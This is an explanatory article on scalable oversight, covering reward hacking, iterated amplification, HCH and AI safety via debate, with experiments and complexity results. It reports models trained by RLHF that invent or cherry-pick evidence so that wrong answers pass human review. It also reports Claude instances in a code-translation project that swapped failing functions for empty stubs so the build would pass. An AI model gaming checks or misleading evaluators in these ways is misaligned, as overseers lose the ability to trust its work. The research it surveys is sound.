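# Amplifying human oversight by having a model debate copies of itself

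## Why one person's judgement runs out as a training signal

Developers train large language models partly on judgements. A person or another model reads what the model wrote and labels it with an answer, a score or a verdict, and training then makes well-rated output more likely. This begins to fail when the output is too long or too difficult for the labeller to judge. Amplification is a family of proposals for raising that limit by giving the labeller copies of the model to work with, so that the label reflects more reasoning than one person could do alone. In iterated amplification, the copies answer the person's subquestions. In debate, they argue against each other and the person decides who won.

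Both proposals date from 2018 and belong to a field called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes one definition of the field's problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The same paper reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production, so most knowledge of these methods comes from experiments and proofs.

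### From a label to a reward

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns labels into a reward. Annotators rank pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model to maximise the predicted score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the labels instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this changes the source of the labels but not the objective. Both methods train the language model to produce answers that a judge, the person or model that reads and labels them, will approve of.

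Approval and correctness can come apart, and a line of arithmetic shows where:

approval rate = P(correct) × P(approve | correct) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong)

A model can raise the total by being right more often or by producing wrong answers that pass more often. The reward reflects only the total, so training favours whichever is easier. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through errors in how the reward is given, and judge hacking is the type in which the judge makes those errors.

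A reviewer may have to accept or reject a very large change to a program, such as the one described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript. Over 11 days in May 2026, instances of Anthropic's model Claude translated its 535,496 lines into another programming language. The change added more than a million lines. Reading it once at one line a second would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, without stopping to think about what the lines do.

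One bug from that project took up only a few lines. The new code asked a library to close a pipe, then released the pipe's memory straight away. The library finishes closing a little later, so it was left holding memory that no longer belonged to it, which it then released a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. If this had been a training run with the reviewer's verdict as the reward, a reviewer who did not know that the library closes late would have approved the code, and the faulty version would have received as much reward as a correct one. It might have received more if it were shorter and easier to read.

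In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asking paid evaluators to grade outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the passages (under two different reward models) and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely moved. Under the reward model built for the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. After training, the models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

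These were 7-billion-parameter models, small even then, and the evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so they would presumably have caught some of the errors with more time. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the two easiest tests for each problem instead of on human verdicts, because they had noticed that their reviewers mostly wrote two or three simple tests. Results on the easy tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while the verdicts of different humans correlated with each other at 0.63. The tests are therefore a fair imitation of a hurried reviewer, which is probably the kind that matters in practice.

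Reviewers seem to hurry when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load per reviewer doubled, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up, though both count only the faults that somebody noticed.

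Labellers may also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) raises this risk for models more capable than their labellers. A model trained on such ratings learns to give only answers its labellers understand.

Hiring more labellers helps with careless mistakes, since independent errors tend to cancel out, but it does little to correct errors that all the labellers share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies these systematic errors as the dangerous ones on tasks that are hard to supervise, because they can go undetected when nobody can score performance directly.

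A model can grade more answers than a person can, but it has blind spots too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that on mathematics problems, the reward from a weaker model rose during training while the share of correct answers fell. When a model grades its own work, the grader and the writer may adapt to the same errors, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). In the worst case, the grader labels every answer "correct".

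### What a person can do, can check, or can do neither for

How soon a person's judgement stops being a useful training signal depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute.

- **Tasks a person can do.** A programmer can write a short function, and a model can learn by imitating the example.
- **Tasks a person can only check.** Few people could control a simulated robot joint by joint through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In the Bun case, a reviewer might fail to find the cause of a crash and still be able to confirm that a patch ends it. Preference labels suit these tasks.
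- **Tasks a person can neither do nor check.** Nobody could have written the whole translation of Bun in 11 days, and nobody could read it and vouch for it.

Irving and colleagues compare the first two levels with the complexity classes P and NP. P is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose answers it can verify quickly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the hardest tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One can sometimes wait to see how a decision turns out, but for a transit system that may take ten years, which is far too slow for training.

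Christiano and colleagues treat automatic checks as a separate source of reward. A game of Go has a score, and a program may have tests. Bun's test suite had about a million assertions, and Sumner relied on it heavily. But tests cover only what somebody thought to write down, so they don't remove the need for a judge. When Sumner told the Claude instances to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stubs, so the packages would have compiled without doing their work.

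A "more complicated judgement" is a verdict that depends on more considerations than the judge could read or work out unaided, though the verdict itself can be a single word, such as "accept". Sometimes there is too much to read, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of asking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. At other times the text is short but the reasoning is hard, as with the pipe, where the verdict depended on a fact about the library that did not appear in the changed lines.

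### Two uses for a copy

A copy is another instance of the same model, with the same weights (the numbers set during training) but its own prompt and role. Copies are appealing as helpers because they improve whenever the model being judged improves.

Copies of the model can answer subquestions. A person comparing two transit plans can ask one copy to estimate construction costs, another to find the groups of passengers each plan serves badly, and another to look for risks. The person still weighs the replies, which involves values as well as facts. Slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* break the network example down into attacks on servers and routers, and eventually into whether one line in a log file is suspicious, which a person can settle. The method assumes that big questions can be broken down this way and that someone can combine the answers.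 Combining them can be harder than it seems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes cases where every individual result is correct but the overall conclusion is wrong, because the uncertainties in the results were related and the person combining them treated them as independent.

Copies can also attack each other's answers. A flaw may be too subtle for the judge to find but clear once somebody points it out. In Sumner's project, one Claude instance wrote the code, and at least two others, which saw only the changed lines, were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. One of them caught the pipe bug. A programmer could then check whether one library keeps using a pipe after the call that closes it, instead of having to judge whether a million lines were sound. Sumner used the attacks to repair code, not to train a model, and he doesn't report how many bugs were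 missed or how many alarms were false. He also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The case shows how an objection can shrink the judge's task, but not how reliably. Objections can also be mistaken or misleading, so debate proposals often let the other copy answer them.

### Judges, baselines and best play

Experiments on these ideas usually need a weak judge, one less capable at the task than the model it judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common framing, in which a trusted but weaker person or model oversees a powerful model that is not yet trusted. Researchers often pick tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the judge, so that they can measure how often the judge is right. They couldn't do this on the tasks that motivate the work.

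Researchers also need a baseline to compare debate with. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares it with asking a judge to evaluate an answer in isolation. But a judge who reads a debate gets both a capable model's arguments and an opponent's replies, and an improvement could come from either. Consultancy separates the two by having a single model argue for one answer unopposed. The opposition added nothing if judges do as well after a consultancy as after a debate, but it explains the improvement if a consultant often talks them into wrong answers and a debater does not. Kenton and colleagues use a similar baseline, in which one model writes a solution of its own choosing and the judge reads it without any critique.

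Training models through debate relies on two more ideas, self-play and equilibrium. Self-play means training a model by having it play both sides of a game against itself, which is how programs reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play will bring debaters close to an equilibrium, and that at every equilibrium of their game both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope concerns the best play that training might reach, so a test with untrained debaters gives only indirect evidence about it.

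### Debate before a judge, and discussion that ends in a vote

The word "debate" has a second meaning in machine learning, and people often cite results about one kind in arguments about the other. In "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and then take a majority vote, with the aim of reaching a better answer. No outside judge gives a verdict, and the models aren't playing a zero-sum game.

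In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much of the benefit of debate comes from the discussion itself. They used five instances of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across seven benchmarks, a single instance averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a plain vote with no discussion 76.9%. Nearly all of the vote's lead over discussion came from one set of arithmetic problems. On the other six benchmarks the two scored about the same, so discussion added little to voting even there.

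Their explanation supposes that every model gives the correct answer a probability p, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on A earlier observations. Each model then reads N answers, of which pN are correct on average, and counts them as new observations. The expected new belief is (pA + pN) / (A + N), which equals p. A single discussion can raise or lower a model's belief in the correct answer, but the average change is zero. The result depends on the models being alike and on their counting answers as votes without weighing the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the vote under other conditions.

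None of this is evidence for or against debate before a judge. A vote gives the correct answer when that answer is already the most common one, and the supervision problem arises because we can't assume it is. If most copies make the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote, whereas a judged debate rewards one copy for exposing it, provided that copy can recognise it.

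## Iterated amplification, in which a person answers with the help of copies

In the method Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a question by combining replies from copies of a model, and the model learns to give that answer on its own. Copies of the improved model can then help the person answer harder questions.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Amplify^H(X) is their name for the team of H and several copies of X. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q1, and a copy of X replies with A1. H reads the reply and asks another, until there have been k of them (the developers fix k in advance). Then H gives a final answer, A. The transcript of the exchange looks like this:

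(Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A)

X could learn from these answers directly, but then a person would have to work through a new transcript for every training example. So the developers train a second model, H', to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies. H' never has to solve a whole problem, so it should need much less data than X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the developers save the transcripts.
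2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H' takes H's place in the team, now Amplify^H'(X), and answers many more questions.
4. X learns from the resulting pairs of questions and final answers.

At first X replies at random, so H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns the answers to the harder ones, and so on. The answers X is trained to imitate keep changing because X is part of the team that produces them, and the team's answers improve as X does. H' also has to keep learning because the replies it reacts to keep changing.

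The loop resembles the one behind AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. A search that runs the network many times finds better moves than the network alone, and the network learns from the search. But while the rules of Go determine who wins, only H's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the replies define a good answer in iterated amplification. In these experiments, X imitated the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many real applications would instead use the team's judgements as a reward, with the team acting as a stronger labeller.

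### Following a permutation for 64 steps

Suppose a table gives a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 64, so each number goes to a number in the same range and no two go to the same place. H is asked where 5 ends up after 64 steps through the table, but can look up only single entries. H asks one copy where 5 lands after 32 steps. If the reply is 40, H asks another copy where 40 lands after 32 steps. If that reply is 17, H answers 17.

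The copies learned to jump 32 steps from an earlier version of the team, which asked for two jumps of 16. That version relied on jumps of 8, and so on down to two steps, which H can manage with two lookups. Six doublings lead from 1 to 64. (The experiments stopped just short of this, at powers below 64.)

Halving saves work only when combined with training, because a full tree of these questions would still end in 64 lookups. At each level, X learns to produce in one step what the team needed two replies to work out, so the team only ever carries out one split at a time. X doesn't have to keep the split and may end up solving the problem quite differently.

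X needs practice on every question that H might ask, which here includes jumps of 32 from any starting number. This is easy to arrange for permutations, but for something like a transit plan, the developers would have to guess what sort of subquestions will come up.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. In each one, H could look up basic facts and always got the correct answer.

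| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number land after many steps? | Two jumps of half the length | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
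| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask again from there | 20,000 |

The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, where the model trains on correct answers. With amplification, X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands or tens of thousands of queries in the table, because H' was learning to split problems rather than solve them. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H', and X trained on each answer about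 ten times, so generating the data took roughly as much computation as training on it.

These results show that the loop can be stable without any outside score, which was not obvious beforehand. They are much weaker evidence about human oversight, because H was a hand-written program that split up the tasks, not a person. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They also expect realistic tasks to need far more examples.

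### A tree of people consulting people

If X matched the team perfectly in every round, it would end up behaving like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can also consult copies, and so on. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes this ideal using a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Christiano calls the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considers it the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he says it has plenty of problems.

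The recursion has to stop somewhere. A commenter, Richard_Kennaway, asked what happens if Hugh answers every question by asking the machine. Another, Vaniver, replied that this Hugh would pass questions on forever without doing any work, but that a sensible Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler parts. The permutation tree ends this way, with jumps that get shorter until a lookup can answer them.

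The definition can also have more than one solution. It requires a machine M whose answers equal those of Hugh with access to M. If Hugh passes every question to M unchanged and repeats the reply, any machine satisfies it. A third commenter, cousin_it, imagined a worse solution, in which an answer brainwashes each Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that bad solutions can exist when the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule them out.

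Nobody knows how capable such a tree would be. When cousin_it proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, Christiano guessed that they could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, who would do about three million years of work in total, one day each. cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano also doubted that a version of HCH built on predicting the human's answers, as the 2018 experiments were, could do everything the underlying predictor can.

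### How errors grow

A deep tree has many places where a mistake can occur. If 64 answers at the bottom are each right 99% of the time, the mistakes are independent and nobody rechecks anything, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99^64, or about 53%. For a permutation, one wrong answer almost always makes the final answer wrong, because two different numbers never lead to the same place, so later correct steps can't undo the error. Small errors can matter less for other questions. For example, a slightly wrong construction cost may not change which transit plan is better.

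The lookups in the toy experiments never failed, but X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it copied, and the team needed several correct replies from X to answer the next harder question. If each round of imitation loses 1% of the team's accuracy and the team needs two correct replies, X would be right 0.99^63 of the time after six doublings, again about 53%. Christiano and colleagues saw only a slight drop in accuracy from one depth to the next, though on tasks where H always split the question correctly.

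Rechecking helps a great deal if the mistakes are independent. Asking three copies and taking the majority would then raise each answer's accuracy from 99% to about 99.97%, and the chance that all 64 answers are right to about 98%. But copies have the same weights and training, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists among the reasons to expect their errors to be more correlated than those of different people. The paper also argues that existing oversight methods lack a good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

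A check against the facts can catch an error even if every copy makes it. In the shortest-path task, H tests whether the suggested first step is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it isn't. This works because there is a fact to look up, but many of the judgements that people want help with have no such fact.

### Can the thinking be split up at all?

Even with perfect replies, somebody has to find useful subquestions. Christiano and colleagues don't require the split to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. They note that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies wouldn't have.

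Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubted that the bar could be met for difficult ideas. He imagined workers who live for one day, arrive knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to use, so a worker without calculus could neither invent it nor understand someone else's explanation of it.

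If the tree produced such an idea, Yudkowsky argued, the workers would be manipulating symbols they didn't understand, like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. The workers' good intentions would then offer little protection, since they couldn't tell whether the system was using the idea for good or ill. He added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can improve through repeated search because the rules determine who won, whereas the people in the tree can only judge by their own opinions.

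Christiano's replies, printed alongside the challenge, accept part of it. He agrees that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He claims that systems go wrong because something in them optimises for the wrong thing, so the aim is to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing it. He concedes that if the combination does introduce it, "we're back to square one". On capability, he thinks that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He says the dispute is about how decomposable cognitive work is, and wants to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

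In the comments, the discussion turned to how long each worker has. One participant thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year, because a newcomer could absorb the earlier results in a day or two. But the participant doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match even one week, because nobody would have time to take in the whole theory. The reply was that the theory itself can be split, with each person responsible for one constraint.

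The hardest case for that reply is a flash of insight. The thread suggests replacing it with a search through a huge number of proposals, but a search that large may turn up a proposal that fools whoever evaluates it. The evaluation would have to be secure against this and also be split into small pieces. It seems right to me to put the burden on evaluation, but this moves the difficulty from producing ideas to judging them, which was the original oversight problem.

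### Trials with people in place of copies

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, looked for evidence by having people do the work that copies would do. In this approach, which Ought called factored cognition, many workers solve a problem together and each sees only a small piece. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions, most of them on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Workers usually had 90 seconds per piece. The groups needed at least one or two hours for questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, so they finished only a few.

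In a second trial, participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from splitting up the work. Ought called both trials exploratory and described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

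Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that by the following year the organisation had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers, partly because the task trees had become extremely large. In the new design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between the answers of two experts who had read a whole music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to deceive, which brings the design close to debate. Each follow-up question went to a new judge, who faced the same choice. The trees still grew, and one ran for over two months, through 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without reaching a verdict.

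Ought (2020) then ran a much smaller experiment. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with supporting subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw a single step, and the claim passed only if every step did. Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, people who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Trees with two levels reached 69% accuracy, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Ought chose the settings that gave 69% after seeing the data, and other settings it reports gave 55% to 67%.

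At the best setting, only one of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed. Under this rule, one weak step is enough to reject a claim, and the judges disagreed widely about individual steps. Lost context also caused problems. One false claim said a film was about high-school activists, and quotes calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review made clear they were older, but no short quote could show this. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. The trials don't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because the tasks were far easier than inventing a new branch of mathematics and the method was still unreliable on them.

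### Summaries of whole books

Models did more of the work in an OpenAI project. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labellers wrote or compared summaries at individual steps and judged each one only against the text the model had been given. Otherwise, a labeller would have had to read the whole book, at more than 50 times the cost per example.

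This method of summarizing books was iterated amplification with some parts missing. The program always split the text in the same way, training began with the short passages, and no single model learned to summarize a whole book in one step.

Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than those written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the individual steps, which would be expected if mistakes accumulate from one step to the next. Training on the full tree was no better than training on its first branch.

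Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A model that could read the whole chapter might avoid this, but a labeller who saw only the passage might still approve the wrong summary. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details spread through a book together show a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to be included in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost before anyone can notice it.

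### Decomposed supervision since 2025

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that subtasks can lose context or be underspecified, and that it is still an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the tree but requires less of the person. An agent divides a complex task into local decisions, and the user selects or ranks options at each one instead of writing full requirements. The agent applies these preferences to later decisions, so a non-expert can guide the work without understanding all of it. This suits questions about what the user wants. But ranking options doesn't show whether the finished work is correct, and it wouldn't help a user find a bug they would otherwise miss, such as the one in Bun's pipe code.

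*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that don't split easily. It keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by expertise. It relies on complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A specialist may be unable to identify the correct answer to a question that spans several fields, but can still reject an answer that is wrong in their own field.

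## The debate game, in which a model argues against its own copy

Iterated amplification depends on someone choosing subquestions that lead to the right answer, whereas in debate an opponent searches for weak points and wins by finding one.

### The rules and the claim behind them

Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of their game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
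2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

The judge also needs instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate takes place during training. Once the model is in use, it can stop after stating its answer, since training should have taught it to give answers that hold up when challenged.

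If the question or the answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can show small parts of it. In the Bun case, Bob could show the reviewer only the lines that closed the pipe and released its memory. But the judge must be able to trust what the debaters show. For example, a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if the coin is never shown. If people don't have time to judge every debate, developers can use a reward model as the judge. It can be weaker than the debaters as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

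The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice says the pipe code is safe. Bob only needs to point out that the library keeps using the pipe after the call to close it. Alice then has to deny this or explain why it does no harm, and every further lie gives Bob something else to check. If the claim is generally true, debaters that lie will lose to debaters that expose lies, and self-play should make honest answers more common. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. It could fail where a lie takes one sentence and the refutation takes a hundred, or where neither debater can find the flaw.

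The debaters choose what to argue for, unlike lawyers in court, so neither has to lie, although Irving and colleagues do assign one side to lie in their experiments. A debater can also admit that it doesn't know. The judge should reward this only if the debater can defend its ignorance against an opponent who claims to know, because otherwise "I don't know" would be a safe answer to every question. If an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well should learn to be honest.

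### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues use an example about holidays to explain how a short debate can settle a large question. Someone asks where to go. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts him ahead again.

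The debate ends when one side resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and then sure of Alaska after hearing about the passport.

A full comparison would cover the beaches, the temperature in each month, the cost, Hawaii, and the replies to every point about each of these. This tree of possible arguments is far too big to show anyone. The debate follows a single path through it, and that path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater picks the statement that helps it most. If there were a better objection to Alaska than Bali, Bob should have raised it. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and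 a novice can see who won by counting the score. Neither a game nor a debate between weak players would provide much evidence about the paths they didn't take.

Suppose that Alice had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" instead of mentioning the passport. She should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because she claimed that Alaska was best and has not answered Bob's counterexample of Bali. If she could switch answers whenever one was challenged, the judge would have to hear a new argument each time, and the debate would grow from a single line of argument back into the tree. Changing one's mind is sensible in ordinary conversation, but training is supposed to produce debaters that start with their best answer.

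For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. This is a problem when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because one bad piece shouldn't defeat the whole case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A commenter in an online discussion of the proposal objected that even a well-calibrated debater, Alice, will be somewhat overconfident about half her points. Her opponent, Bob, can concentrate on half the points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one where her confidence was furthest off. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

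The commenter also doubted that strong debaters would argue like the pair in the example, since Alice would know about expedited passports and wouldn't bring up the passport. Irving agreed that the example was too simple and said he wasn't satisfied with the existing picture of near-optimal debates.

### From P to PSPACE

To see how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, a program that runs quickly and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. They give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alice tries to make H output 1, and Bob tries to make it output 0. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

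| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two, by Alice then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = 1, with n variables | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | The same, with that many variables | PSPACE |

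In P, the judge H works alone, and in NP it checks a solution that Alice supplies. The third row covers the first two moves of the holiday debate. Alice names a destination x, Bob names a rival y, and H outputs 1 if x is at least as good as y. Alice can be sure of winning only if no rival is better than her choice. With a thousand destinations, H makes one comparison, while searching for the best would take 999.

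PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if solving them takes exponential time. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of its state stays small.

The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge H for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result does most of the work. Any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE can be written in the form

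the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = 1

where H is fast and the number of variables is polynomial. Use this H as the judge, and let Alice choose x₀, x₂ and so on while Bob chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. If the answer is yes, the formula is true, so Alice has a first choice that keeps it true whatever Bob does next, then another, and so on until H outputs 1. If the answer is no, every choice Alice makes leaves Bob a reply that keeps the formula false, and H outputs 0. Either way, the debater with the right answer can force a win.

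### Counting primes in four rounds

For example, suppose the judge can check only one number at a time, and Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In each round, Alice splits her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob names the half where he thinks her count is wrong.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Half Bob names |
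|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. Over the four rounds, the judge only had to confirm that each pair of counts added up to the number above it, so the debate required one primality check instead of sixteen.

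Alice could have put the false prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have avoided having one, because if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. If she had truthfully claimed six, she could have given the true count for every half, and the last number would have confirmed her claim whichever halves Bob chose. Bob has to play well too. If he had chosen 1–8 in the first round, where Alice's count was correct, she could have defended it in every later round and won with a false total.

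Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The same halving works for a simulation. Alice states where the process stands halfway through and at the end, Bob names the half that contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The permutation question from iterated amplification, about where a number lands after 64 steps, would take six rounds. Alice and Bob pursue only the half that Bob disputes, whereas in amplification the answer depends on both halves of each split.

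In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added a technique called cross-examination. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues used a form of it in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) to work out how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes out an entire computation, and Bob points to one wrong step. In the primes example, Alice could write a running total of primes after each number from 1 to 16, and Bob would write "15". The judge would then look at her totals for 14 and 15, see that she had added one, and check whether 15 is prime.

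For a computation of s logic gates, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, which is close to the minimum when every bit of the question matters. Longer computations need somewhat more, and the formula gives 43 bits for a trillion gates. The debaters still have to write out the trillion values and find the wrong one.

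### What the theorem leaves out

Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake.

Even counting primes takes the debaters a lot of computation. If the range contains every number of up to 100 bits, the debate takes only 100 rounds, but Alice has to begin with a count of all the primes in the range. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. An honest debater that can't do this computation has no reliable way to win.

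Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters can predict how a person would judge a sentence but have no program to inspect. Some famous theorems about checking the work of a single powerful prover no longer hold when the problem involves a black box, so the paper makes two provers compete. Their example is a long legal contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. The person would judge a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. However, the model has to be able to write out its reasoning in steps that a careful person could check.

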